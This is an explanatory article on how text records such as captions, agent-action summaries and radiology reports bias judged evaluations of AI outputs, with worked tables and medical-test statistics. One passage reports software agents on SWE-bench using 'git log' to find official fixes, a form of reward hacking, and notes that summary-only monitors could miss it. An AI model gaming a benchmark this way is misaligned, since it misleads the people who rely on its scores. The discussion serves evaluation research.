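# Evaluating AI outputs against an imperfect written record of the truth

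## From the facts to a score: the steps of a judged evaluation

Researchers measuring how often an AI system gets things right usually rely on a judge, either a person or, increasingly, another model, to read each output and decide whether it is acceptable. Many outputs concern something outside the text, such as the contents of a photograph or the actions of a software agent. The judge often can't see these directly and works instead from a text record, such as a caption, a report, an action log or a one-line description. The published score then depends on the quality of the record as well as the outputs. Most of the useful vocabulary for this problem comes from medical researchers, who have dealt with a similar one for decades because they often have to assess a new diagnostic test by comparing it with an older test that also makes mistakes.

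### One answer, from photograph to score

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper that introduced the image-reading model LLaVA, includes a test with a photograph of an open refrigerator. The model was asked whether there was strawberry-flavoured yogurt inside, and it answered yes. The researchers list this as a failure because the fridge contains yogurt and strawberries, but no strawberry yogurt.

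The judge, a text-only version of GPT-4, received the question, a written description of the photograph and the answers of two assistants, and gave each answer a mark from 1 to 10. The description is unusually careful. It covers the box of strawberries, the bag of carrots on top of the box and the three yogurts. It gives the brand and flavour of the large yogurt (non-fat) and one of the small ones (blueberry), but for the other small one, the annotator wrote that both were unknown. A judge with only this description therefore cannot tell whether LLaVA's answer is wrong. It has to guess, either marking the answer down because nothing supports it or letting it pass because the unidentified yogurt might be strawberry.

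The chain has four links: the truth (what the fridge contained), the text record (the description), the verdict (the judge's mark) and the score (calculated from all the marks). To calculate the score, the researchers expressed LLaVA's marks on 60 questions about 24 photographs as a percentage of the marks GPT-4 gave its own answers, which it had written from the same descriptions. LLaVA scored 67.3% overall.

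Error can enter at every step. Whoever writes the record may leave something out or get it wrong. The judge may misread the record, fill a gap with a guess, or apply a stricter standard than the researchers intended. The arithmetic in the last step depends on a small sample and on decisions such as what to do with an empty or garbled answer.

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) measured some of these errors separately. They study what they call mirage, where a model answers a question about an image although it received a blank or wrong image. Their judge, GPT-5.5, reads a caption of at most twelve words, usually written by another model and never reviewed. To check how the captions affected the verdicts, the researchers ran the same judge again on 12,000 responses with the images attached instead. The verdict stayed the same for 97.9% of them.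 The judge counted slightly more mirages with captions than with images, as 162 responses counted as mirages only with captions and 93 only with images.

They then asked people to label 420 responses without knowing the judge's verdicts. After reweighting to the full pool, the judge's mirage rate was 39% and the human rate was 25%. In this study, the judge's reading of the evidence caused far more error than the captions did. That probably isn't true of the fridge example. To spot a mirage, a judge mostly needs to know what kind of picture the model received, and a twelve-word caption can include that, but the flavour of one small cup is the sort of detail a short caption leaves out. When the researchers counted garbled responses as mirages in the human labels, as the judge's rule did, agreement between judge and humans rose from 0.63 to 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, a measure explained below.

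### Reading a two-by-two table

Suppose a model answers 200 questions about photographs. A careful person checks every answer against the photograph and finds 40 wrong. A judge working from captions flags 48 as wrong. These numbers are invented but within the range found in real studies.

| | Answer wrong | Answer right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| Judge passes it | 8 | 144 | 152 |
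| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The judge is the index test, the test whose accuracy is in question. The person with the photographs is the reference standard, which the index test has to match. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a reporting guideline for studies of medical tests, uses both terms. A "positive" case here is a wrong answer. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the judge flags (32 of 40, or 80%). Specificity is the share of negative cases that it passes (144 of 160, or 90%). Prevalence is the share of positive cases in the population (40 of 200, or 20%). Machine-learning papers tend to call sensitivity "recall" and pair it with precision, the share of flags that are correct (32 of 48, or 67%).

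Papers differ on which outcome counts as positive. *KnowVis* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, treats a failed image as positive, while *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) treats a correct answer as positive. Switching the convention swaps sensitivity and specificity, so a reader who overlooks the difference will mistake a lenient judge for a strict one.

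Prevalence needs similar care because investigators may choose how many cases of each kind to test. Remein and Wilkerson, whose figures *Biostatistics* reprints, tried a blood-sugar test on 70 diabetic patients and 510 presumably healthy people. It was positive in 56 of the diabetics and 49 of the others, giving a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, much like the judge above. But 70 out of 580 doesn't estimate how common diabetes is, because the investigators chose the size of each group. Likewise, when AI evaluators add extra failures to a test set, the share of failures in it doesn't estimate how often the AI fails.

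Youden's index summarizes the table in one number, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which here is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7. A judge that flags a quarter of all answers at random catches 25% of the wrong ones and passes 75% of the right ones, so its index is zero. Some papers instead use balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.5 for a judge that flags at random. Doubling balanced accuracy and subtracting one gives Youden's index. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested three judges on whether claims agreed with a source document. Without the document, their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587, a Youden's index of at most 0.17. With the document, the index rose to between 0.55 and 0.59.

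Cohen's kappa answers a different question, namely how far two raters agree beyond what luck would produce. In the table the judge and the person agree on 32 + 144 = 176 answers, or 88%. Some of that would happen anyway. The judge flags 24% of answers and the person finds 20% wrong, so if the two had nothing to do with each other they would both say "wrong" on 0.24 × 0.20 = 4.8% of answers and both say "right" on 0.76 × 0.80 = 60.8%. Chance agreement is therefore 65.6%. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most there could be:

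kappa = (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) = 0.65

The same 88% agreement can correspond to quite different kappas. The judge in *KnowVis* matched human pass-or-fail decisions on 88% of 480 images, with a kappa of 0.76. That implies chance agreement of only about 51%, so passes and failures must have been close to evenly split. Kappa depends on the failure rate even when the judge's sensitivity and specificity are fixed. If they stay at 80% and 90% but only 2% of answers are wrong, raw agreement rises to about 90% and kappa falls to 0.21. A reader can therefore learn little from a kappa on one test set about how the same judge would do on another with a different failure rate. Kappa also treats the two raters alike, so it doesn't show which one was mistaken when they disagree.

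### The failure rate and the judge's accuracy

People use a table like this to estimate two separate things, and reports on AI evaluations often slide from one to the other.

One is the failure rate of the outputs, or equivalently the share that are good. Here the judge is only a measuring instrument, like a screening test in a public-health survey. In the example, the judge's verdicts give a failure rate of 24% when the real rate is 20%, because the 16 false alarms outnumber the 8 misses. The two kinds of error cancel only if they are equal in number. Lee and colleagues show how to correct the measured rate using the judge's sensitivity and specificity, assuming that human labels are the truth.

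The other is the accuracy of the judge, or of a monitor, which is a judge that watches a stream of AI activity for misbehaviour. Here the judge is the index test, and human labels or an answer key serve as the reference standard. Every disagreement counts as the judge's mistake, even when the reference standard is wrong.

That can greatly overstate the judge's error rate. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, compared its judge with a simple program that checks whether an answer matches the text of the key. The two disagreed on 2,682 of 128,613 answers, about 2%. One of the researchers reviewed 150 of the disagreements and sided with the judge in 91% of them, because the program had mishandled synonyms and formatting. The researchers therefore estimated the judge's error rate at 0.18%, less than a tenth of the rate they would get by counting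 every disagreement as the judge's error. This estimate leaves out errors that the judge and the program share, and since both use the same answer key, a wrong entry in the key can cause both to make the same error.

Afrasyab (2026) estimated both quantities in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, which tested whether a special prompt makes medical chatbots less likely to give a confident answer when the case lacks the necessary information. On 1,200 pairs of answers, the failure rate, measured by a small GPT model acting as judge, was 49.3% with an ordinary prompt and 24.7% with the special one. Afrasyab then treated the judge as the index test and compared its verdicts with those of three physicians, who rated 66 usable answers from a set enriched with likely failures. By majority, the physicians found six answers unsafe.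 The judge had flagged all six, for a sensitivity of 100%, but it passed only 55% of the safe ones.

The sensitivity estimate rests on only six cases, and its confidence interval runs from 61% to 100%. The low specificity is better established, and it means that false alarms make up a large part of the reported unsafe rate. A judge from another company scored the same 1,200 pairs and found an improvement of 13 points, where the original judge had found almost 25. The original judge's specificity must also have been higher on the answers written under the special prompt than on the physicians' sample, because if it had wrongly flagged 45% of safe answers everywhere, it could not have flagged only 24.7% of those answers. Bossuyt and colleagues warn medical researchers that a test's sensitivity and specificity shift with the mix of cases.

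### How the text record gets into both

A faulty record affects the failure rate through verdicts like the one on the yogurt. It also affects the judge's measured accuracy, but this effect is easier to miss because it occurs through the reference standard.

Suppose the person checking the 200 answers had the captions but not the photographs. The captions leave out the detail that exposes 10 of the 40 wrong answers, including all 8 that the judge missed. The person now passes those 10 and finds only 30 wrong answers, all of which the judge flagged. The judge's measured sensitivity rises from 80% to 100%, although its verdicts haven't changed, and the human estimate of the failure rate drops from 20% to 15%. Both numbers are now wrong, but the close match between judge and human makes them look trustworthy.

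Something similar can happen even when the person has the picture. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026), a study of how misleading text affects models that read images, tested a version of its judge that received only the question, the model's answer and a short written answer called the "visual truth". A human auditor with access to the image then approved between 99.2% and 100% of the original judge's labels for each model. But the auditor was judging whether the judge had correctly compared the model's answer with the "visual truth", so the figure is good evidence that the judge can compare two pieces of text. The researchers acknowledge that these checks do not establish that every "visual truth" is correct.

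Some evaluators deliberately make the judge rely on the written record. *FREAK* (2026), a benchmark of images that may clash with common sense, includes the image in its grading prompt but instructs the judge to ignore its own observation of the image and grade solely by the written answers. This is reasonable if the people who wrote the answers see the images more accurately than the judge does, but the judge will repeat any mistake they made.

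A text given to a judge is not a record in this sense if the question is about the text itself. When a judge checks whether a summary agrees with an article, the article is the truth. Afrasyab's physicians likewise needed only the text of a written case, because they were deciding whether it contained enough information.

### Where the medical work came from, and the trouble with "gold standard"

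Doctors were arguing about the error rates of their tests more than a century ago. *The Law of Chance as Applied to Diagnostic Tests* (1914) considers a test that is positive in 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. According to the article, doctors tended to order new tests only for patients who probably had the disease, so experience gradually convinced them that the tests were good. With this test, 90% of positive results are right when half the patients have the disease, but only about 8% are right when one in a hundred has it.

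The article made an exception for direct demonstration, such as removing a piece of muscle that contains the parasite. Most later work concerns cases without such conclusive evidence. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews 209 articles on the subject and distinguishes two departures from the ideal. In the first, doctors give the trusted test, called the reference standard, to only some of the patients, perhaps because it is expensive or invasive. In the second, the reference standard is sometimes wrong.

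Medical researchers often call their reference a "gold standard". The STARD guideline reserves that term for a reference with no errors and calls the best available method a "reference standard". People say "gold standard" when they mean the best available method, and readers then take the reference for the truth. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) notes that no test is perfect. For endometriosis, the traditional reference is surgery, with or without examination of the tissue. According to *The problem with the 'truth'*, it has known limitations, and clinicians are unsure what the gold standard now is. "Ground truth", the usual phrase in machine learning, can mislead in the same way. It often means one radiologist's labels, and a model trained on them learns to reproduce that radiologist's opinion.

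### When two tests make the same mistakes

The harm done by an imperfect reference depends heavily on whether it errs on the same cases as the index test. The errors are easier to handle when the two tests are conditionally independent, meaning that among cases with the same true status, an error by one test makes an error by the other neither more nor less likely. The caption example above did not meet this condition, because the judge missed only answers that the person also missed.

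*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) contains an error of each kind. The researchers used a model as judge to identify the diagnoses in patients' records, which became the reference labels, and the diagnoses in text generated by medical language models. Failed calls to the judge's software duplicated some records and left 29 patients with doubtful negative labels. A reviewer reversed 24 of those labels. A failed call has no obvious connection with what a record contains, so such errors should be roughly independent of the judge's errors on the generated text.

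The other error was systematic, as the judge tended to report a diagnosis when the text mentioned only symptoms. The reviewer checked the positive labels that rested on symptoms alone and reversed 118 of 186 among the reference labels and 890 of 1,084 among the generated texts. Because the error affected both sets of labels, a model that only repeated a patient's symptoms could have appeared to reveal the diagnosis. In an earlier check on 300 generated texts, the judge had agreed with a human on 85%, with a kappa of 0.72, which many readers would find reassuring.

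Two different readers can also make the same errors because they rely on the same evidence. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of software that finds inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, either the reference was a human reading of the same image the software received, or the reviewers could not establish what the reference was. An ordinary dental X-ray does not show most of this disease. In one series of human cadavers, a single digital view revealed 27% of the cases that tissue samples confirmed. Neither a dentist nor the software can see what is missing from the X-ray. One commercial product family had a sensitivity of 92.3% against human readings of the same images, and 47.9% against three-dimensional scans that readers assessed blind. These figures come from separate evaluations,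 so the difference in reference may not account for the whole gap.

Separate evidence does not guarantee independence, because some cases are hard for everybody. In the mirage study by Ahmed and colleagues, the two human annotators disagreed on 13 of 140 responses to blank images and on 46 of 140 responses to wrong images of the right general kind. The judge's agreement with the settled human labels was also lower in the second group, with a kappa of 0.60 compared with 0.91 for blank images.

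## What is lost when the truth is written down

The annotator who described the refrigerator noted that one yogurt's flavour was unknown, but most records contain no such warning. A caption usually reads just as smoothly when its writer has missed something, so a judge who has only the caption can't tell where the gaps are. The harm depends on what is missing and on the question the judge has to settle.

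### Four kinds of loss

The simplest kind of loss is omission, where the writer leaves out something true. In *Read Before You Use* (2026), a study of how models use stored images, researchers replaced the images with captions from other models. One picture showed a player holding seeds, and neither of two captions identified the seeds. Another showed a whiteboard with some dates crossed out. The captions didn't mention the crossings-out, and nobody could answer the question without them.

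A record can also contain a false statement. In *Theia*, Giano, Severini and colleagues (2026) had two models caption the same 100,000 photographs from a collection of disaster images. For a photograph of a crashed military aircraft at night, the larger model described an aircraft wreck, but the smaller one described a pleasure boat, partly under dark water, with an object on deck that was "probably an anchor windlass".

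Coarsening replaces a specific fact with a general one that is still true. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that helps people search the logs of software agents for misbehaviour. A model summarizes each of the agent's steps in about ten words and is instructed not to name files, libraries or functions. One phrase suggested in the instructions is "read lines from a source file", which would apply equally to an agent opening the file it has to repair and to one opening a file that contains the answers.

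The same instructions ask for a second line of about ten words, starting with "For", that gives the agent's motive. This line adds interpretation, because the summarizing model infers the motive from the action and the computer's response. The inference may well be right, and an expert's interpretation can be the most valuable part of a record, but a judge who reads only the summary cannot check it.

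Omissions and coarse descriptions leave a question open, so the judge has to guess or decline to answer. A false statement is worse in one respect, since a judge who follows the record faithfully will be wrong and have no reason for doubt. Evaluators often turn an omission into a false statement by treating whatever the record doesn't mention as absent, such as a fire left out of a caption. Giano and colleagues did this when they asked whether each caption contained or described a given type of disaster and counted every "no" as a negative.

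### The best any judge could do

A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, applies here. In words, if someone produces one thing by working only from another, the product can't contain more information about the world than its source did. Let Y be the verdict a case deserves, E everything the judge receives about it (the record and the AI's output) and V the verdict the judge gives. If V depends only on E, apart perhaps from a coin toss, then

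I(Y; V) ≤ I(Y; E)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A cleverer judge can get closer to this limit but can't pass it.

The same assumption also limits how accurate the judge can be. Suppose two cases deserve different verdicts but have the same record and output. The judge receives the same input for both, so if it follows a fixed rule, it gives both the same verdict and gets one wrong. If it instead flags each case with probability p, it is right about the bad case with probability p and about the good case with probability 1 − p, which averages one correct verdict out of two whatever p is.

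Suppose a model answers 500 questions about photographs. For 400 of them, the written description of the photograph is enough to tell whether the answer is right. For the other 100, the description lists a yogurt of unknown flavour, in the same words each time, and the model answers that the yogurt is strawberry.

| | Answer wrong | Answer right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description settles it | 40 | 360 | 400 |
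| Description leaves it open | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 110 | 390 | 500 |

A judge does best on the 100 open cases by flagging them all, which is right 70 times, so its accuracy can be at most (400 + 70) / 500 = 94%. Choosing to flag them requires information that the yogurt is usually not strawberry. If the judge passes all 100 instead, its accuracy is 86%. The general way to find the maximum number of correct verdicts is to group the cases by what the judge receives, count the more common correct verdict in each group, and add up the counts.

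The most accurate judge overestimates the failure rate, flagging 140 answers, or 28%, when only 22% are wrong. On average, a judge that flagged 70 of the 100 open cases at random would report the correct 22%, but it would be right on only 58 of those cases (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30), and its overall accuracy would fall to 91.6%. Improving a judge's accuracy on a poor record may therefore make the published failure rate less accurate.

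The limit holds only if the judge has no information beyond the record. Differences between two outputs may provide a clue that the record lacks, for instance if one model mentions a picture of fruit on the cup. The limit also understates the harm done by false statements in the record, because it assumes an ideal judge. If a captioner always wrote "boat" for a wrecked aircraft, an ideal judge could learn what "boat" meant, but a real judge would believe the caption.

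### How much captions keep

Researchers can estimate how much of the needed information survives in a caption by having a text-only model answer questions about the image from the caption alone. *CaptionQA* (2025) does this with 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images, covering everyday photographs, documents, product pages and scenes for robots. Allowing for lucky guesses, a good score shows that the information survived, but a bad one could mean either that the caption lacked it or that the model failed to use it.

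*Read Before You Use* assessed the captions more directly. It checked whether captions were sufficient to answer questions about 245 items whose images had been sufficient. Captions from GPT-4o-mini were fully sufficient for 60.8% of the items, and those from Qwen3-VL-4B for 67.3%. If a judge had to make a yes-or-no decision on such items and could only guess at random on the rest, its accuracy would be at most about 80% with the GPT-4o-mini captions and 84% with the Qwen3-VL-4B captions. These limits are somewhat pessimistic because some of the remaining captions were partly sufficient.

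More detailed captions preserve more of what a model needs, though not always enough. *MindCube* (2025) tests whether models can work out the layout of a space from a few views. Replacing the images with brief captions lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision-7B by 12.91% and of RoboBrain-8B by 7.83%. Longer captions, written in response to a prompt that asked specifically about spatial relationships, caused smaller drops. The quality of the captioner matters too. In *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), a text-only model correctly answered over 75% of a set of reasoning questions when given captions from the two largest of four captioning models.

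The loss hardly matters for some tasks. The mirage study by Ahmed and colleagues is the clearest case, because the judge needed to know only the general subject of each picture. On a second, smaller batch of responses, the judge found a mirage rate of 51.4% when given captions and 51.1% when given images.

In *Vision-Free Retrieval*, Ntinou, Xenos and colleagues (2025) removed the images from image search. They had a model write a detailed description of each picture and a structured list of its objects, then compared search queries with this text. Their system matched and often beat systems that compare the query with the image itself. The data-processing inequality allows this because it only limits an ideal reader, and the image-based systems were far from ideal. Many of them treat a sentence as little more than an unordered set of words. A description can lose information and still leave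 the rest in a form that a particular model uses better. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a judge with the image will beat one with a good description, although only the judge with the image could notice what the description lacks.

### Judges that read only text

The judge in *Visual Instruction Tuning* was a version of GPT-4 that accepted only text, so it worked from a written record of each image. Besides the refrigerator test, the paper includes a second test with 30 ordinary photographs and 90 questions. For each of these photographs, the judge received several short captions and a list of bounding boxes, each giving an object's name and four numbers for its position. The paper prints one such record, for a photograph of people packing luggage into a car. The car is a sport utility vehicle in one caption and a van in another. The boxes give the position of each person and suitcase,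 but not their colour or what anyone is doing.

"Visual Instruction Tuning" describes GPT-4's answers, written from each photograph's captions and bounding boxes, as an "approximate theoretical upper bound". That is reasonable for a model that has only this record. But LLaVA had the photographs, so it could in principle mention something true that the record lacked, and the judge, also GPT-4, would have had no evidence for it. The best version of LLaVA reached 85.1% of GPT-4's score overall, with 96.5% on complex reasoning questions and a low of 75.3% on detailed descriptions. LLaVA's mistakes probably explain much of the shortfall on descriptions, but correct details that the judge could not confirm may have contributed, and the scores don't separate the two.

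Judges that accept images have since become common. *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (2026) reuses the 24 images from the test with the refrigerator, and its judge, GPT-4V, receives each image along with the two answers it compares. But some researchers still withhold the image on purpose.

Giano and colleagues needed to know what the text of their captions conveyed without the photographs, because they wanted to use the captions to train small models that would never see the originals. Their judge read each caption and decided whether it described particular disaster types, including types that human annotators had not assigned to the photograph. The captions from the smaller model conveyed 46.0% of the types that applied, and those from the larger model 46.9%. When the judge found a disaster type in a caption, the annotators had assigned that type about 77% of the time.

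The averages don't show how widely the results varied by type of disaster. With the smaller model's captions, the judge found 84.6% of the fires but only 3.7% of the earthquakes and 0.9% of the storm surges. A photograph of a collapsed house may look much the same whatever the cause, and the researchers had told the captioning models to avoid subjective deductions. A caption that described the rubble without naming a cause would have followed the instructions and still counted as a miss. So part of the measured loss probably comes from comparing a description with an interpretation.

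The human labels also contained errors. Annotators had marked one picture of a small contained fire as "on fire" and a nearly identical one as not, and they had missed bicycle accidents that the captions described correctly. Giano and colleagues conclude that their figures are a lower bound on how well the models describe the images. That is plausible but not certain, because a caption and a label can also be wrong in the same way, which raises the score.

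Hodoscope's summaries of agents' actions leave out detail deliberately. Zhong and colleagues wanted actions with the same purpose to end up close together on a map, whatever project the agent was working on, so that a person could spot behaviour unusually common in one group of agents. They tested this on SWE-bench, a benchmark on which agents fix known software bugs. A faulty setup had let one model's agents use "git log", which lists a project's past changes, to find the official fix. A reviewer following the tool's suggested order reached the first confirmed case of cheating after about 3 actions with summaries, compared with 31 with the raw text.

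The summaries only guide the search, and the reviewer can open the raw action before deciding anything. A monitor that read only the summaries would be in a much weaker position, because an agent that looks through old changes to find out when a bug appeared and one that looks there for the answer could easily get the same ten-word summary. Even the raw action is sometimes not enough. When Zhong and colleagues showed one such command to Claude Opus 4.6, it called it "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after they gave it a report explaining the exploit.

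### Chest X-rays labelled twice

Captions and ten-word summaries are short, and models write most of them. Radiology reports are a harder test of the idea that the record is at fault, because trained doctors write them with care. They are also the source of the labels in most large public collections of chest X-rays. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) measured how far labels taken from reports differ from labels that radiologists assign by looking at the image.

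The study used 650 cases from Cambridge University Hospitals, each with one frontal X-ray and its report. Two consultant radiologists labelled the X-rays without seeing the reports or the patients' histories. They marked each possible finding as negative, uncertain or positive, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two consultants separately labelled the reports without seeing the X-rays.

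Across 12 types of abnormality, 469 of the 794 positives in the image labels (59%) were negative in the reports, and 245 of the 618 positives in the reports (40%) were negative in the image labels. The researchers counted a source as negative for a finding whether it ruled the finding out or did not mention it, so the 59% includes both real contradictions and findings that the reporting doctor may have seen but not thought worth mentioning.

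The direction of disagreement between the reports and the image labels depended on the condition. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, 123 of the 165 cases labeled positive from the images were not positive in the reports. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces, most of the disagreement was in the other direction, and 93 of the 148 cases positive in the reports were not positive in the image labels.

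The study measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes a disagreement between "positive" and "negative" more than one involving "uncertain". On four common findings, the two readers of the reports agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.80 to 0.94, with the highest value for consolidation. Yet for consolidation, the report labels agreed with the image labels at only about 0.22, the lowest of the four. Even for pleural effusion, fluid around the lung that is comparatively easy to see, the figure was only about 0.55.

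A kappa of 0.94 shows that the reports were clearly written and that two competent people understood them the same way. It doesn't show that the reports were right, because both people read the same words, and anything the reporting doctor left out or misread was missing or wrong for both. Agreement between two separately written records is better evidence, but both records can still be incomplete. In the study by Giano and colleagues, the judge rated the two captions of each disaster photograph as closely similar, at 78.65 out of 100 on average, although each model's captions failed to convey more than half of the labelled disaster types.

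### Which model comes out best

Fytas and colleagues then ranked a range of image-reading models, once against the image labels and once against the report labels. They ranked each model by how often it scored a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Across all models, the two rankings were similar. Their rank correlation (where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation) was about 0.96 for pleural effusion and between 0.80 and 0.89 for the other three findings.

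These figures are reassuring mainly because the models differed so much in quality, and almost any set of labels will separate a good model from one that is barely better than chance. Several of the strongest models were vision-language models that the researchers had trained further on X-rays from the same hospitals. Among all the models trained this way, the correlation for atelectasis was 0.21 ± 0.22, which is compatible with no relation. The model that ranked first for atelectasis on the report labels ranked ninth on the image labels, and the model that ranked first for consolidation on the image labels ranked thirteenth on the report labels.

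The near-zero correlation applies only to atelectasis in that family of models, whose scores were so close that small shifts could reorder them. One model, MRM, also stayed first on the average of the four findings whichever labels the researchers used. A poor record can thus preserve a rough ranking, but it is less reliable for choosing between the leading models, which is the decision people most often consult a benchmark to make.

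### Losses between the report and the label

Two sections of the same report can also disagree. Many reports have a "Findings" section, which describes what the radiologist saw, and an "Impression", which gives the conclusions. Fytas and colleagues had radiologists label the two sections separately for a second set of 735 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a hospital in Boston. The average kappa between the sections was 0.31. For pleural effusion it was 0.33, lower than the 0.45 between the Findings and labels from a separate reading of the X-ray. An Impression probably leaves out minor observations and adds clinical judgement, so labels extracted from it measure something different from labels extracted from the Findings.

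Software that turns reports into labels can introduce further errors. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025), two radiologists checked the published labels of 120 X-rays from each of two large collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels in either collection. In one case the reporting doctor wrote "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", but the software labelled the patient as having pneumonia.

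At least one of the radiologists disputed the label for 70 of the CheXpert images. Rafferty and Rajan checked the reports for these images, which supported the radiologists in 64 cases and the published label in 5. Most of these errors therefore arose when labels were extracted from the reports, and a more accurate reading could have avoided them. This doesn't contradict the Cambridge results. Rafferty and Rajan checked reports only where a label was already disputed, so 64 out of 70 doesn't estimate how often reports and images agree in general. The Cambridge team had radiologists read the reports, which removes most extraction errors, and large differences remained.

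### Why the image is not simply the truth

The 59% is the share of abnormalities that reports miss only if the image labels are correct, and there are good reasons to doubt that they are. The two consultants often disagreed about the images. Their kappa was 0.67 for pleural effusion but only 0.15 for atelectasis, so the final atelectasis label often depended on the senior radiologist's opinion.

The consultants also lacked the patient's history, which the reporting doctors had. The senior radiologist noted that many discrepancies came from interpreting signs without it. A pale patch on an X-ray is a "lung opacity", a broad term for any area of increased density. Calling it consolidation often means inferring a cause, such as an infection, and a doctor who knows the patient has a fever can do that more reliably. Someone with only the image may reasonably stop at "opacity". This would explain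 why consolidation appeared so often in the reports but not in the image labels. Here the added interpretation may have made the record more accurate.

A report can contain information about the patient that no one could recover from the X-ray, because the doctor also had the patient's history. The data-processing inequality would limit the report to what the X-ray contains only if the doctor had worked from the X-ray alone. The study includes no third source, such as a CT scan, that could show who was right, so neither the 59% nor the 40% is an error rate.

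Fytas and colleagues conclude that image labels are better for testing whether a model detects what is visible in an X-ray, while report labels are better for testing whether it agrees with a doctor's interpretation of the whole case. The choice of labels changes the models' scores as well as their rankings. For consolidation, the models averaged 0.77 against the image labels and 0.71 against the report labels, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

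## How judges behave when the record is incomplete

The study that compared chest X-rays with reports counted a finding as negative if the report didn't mention it. A judge also has to choose how to treat missing information whenever its record leaves a question open. It often has no instructions for this, and the published score doesn't show how it handled the gap.

### Three ways to handle a gap

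When the record doesn't cover an answer, a judge can fall back on its own knowledge, treat the answer as false, or let it pass. Suppose a model answers 500 questions about a company's products, and the judge checks the answers against a catalogue that covers 400 of the questions. The model gets 40 of those 400 wrong and 40 of the other 100 wrong, so its real failure rate is 16%. The judge makes no mistakes on the 400 covered questions, so the failure rate it reports depends on how it handles the other 100.

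| What the judge does with the gap | Wrong answers caught | Right answers passed | Failure rate it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats silence as denial | 80 of 80 | 360 of 420 | 28% |
| Passes the answer | 40 of 80 | 420 of 420 | 8% |
| Uses its own knowledge | 72 of 80 | 408 of 420 | 16.8% |

The last row looks best because it assumes that the judge's own knowledge gives the right verdict on 80% of the uncovered answers. A judge with less knowledge would do worse. A judge trained on much the same text as the model it is judging may also share that model's mistakes and mark them as correct.

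Some judges treat anything missing from the record as false, which database researchers call the closed-world assumption. If the record lists facts that support an answer, as a catalogue does, this causes false alarms, because the judge rejects correct answers whose supporting facts are missing. Other records list faults, such as product recalls, and a judge that relies on an incomplete list will miss errors, passing an answer that recommends a product whose recall isn't listed. Experiments on judges have found both false alarms and misses.

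### Falling back on the judge's own knowledge

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a judge can rely on its own knowledge when grading. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Experts graded 1,200 answers from six models. Five of these models also served as judges, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

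In one task, the judge saw two answers and had to pick the correct one. The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Questions GPT-4o had got wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o judged well only on questions it could answer correctly. When it wrote its own reference for a question it couldn't answer correctly, its verdicts got worse, presumably because it was comparing both responses with a wrong answer. The other four judges also agreed less with the experts on questions the judges themselves had got wrong, and on those questions their own answers never helped them choose between two responses.

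Expert references helped a great deal, but the figures may slightly overstate the benefit. The experts had the same references while grading, so an error in one could have misled both them and the judge. Such errors are common in less carefully made benchmarks. Krumdick and colleagues checked the reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the 40 borrowed questions and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

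Several studies suggest that judges tend to be lenient when they have no reference answer. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they often accepted wrong answers. Adding the reference changed up to 85% of the correct-or-incorrect decisions in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human labels on the subset that had them. The 12 judges in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) gave ratings clustered near the top of the scale. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), which used questions about perovskite solar cells, two small open-weight judges failed to tell right answers from wrong ones without the reference answers.

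Judges aren't always lenient, though. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, the October 2026 study that tested judges with and without a source document, Kumar and colleagues asked a judge to find errors in news summaries without showing it the articles. It flagged 80% of the correct sentences. The instructions probably explain much of the difference from Kranti and Vajjala's results. Their judges had to decide whether an answer was correct, while this judge had a list of error types to look for, and the researchers counted any error it reported in at least one of three runs.

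A judge's beliefs can also make it too strict. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge questions that each had one correct and one invented answer, and withheld the supporting facts. When they also removed the question, the judge's balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 to 0.790, though they had expected it to fall. The share of correct answers it flagged dropped from 54% to 20%. One explanation is that the question led the judge to come up with its own answer and mark down anything different. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the experiment can't confirm this.

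### Giving the judge the source

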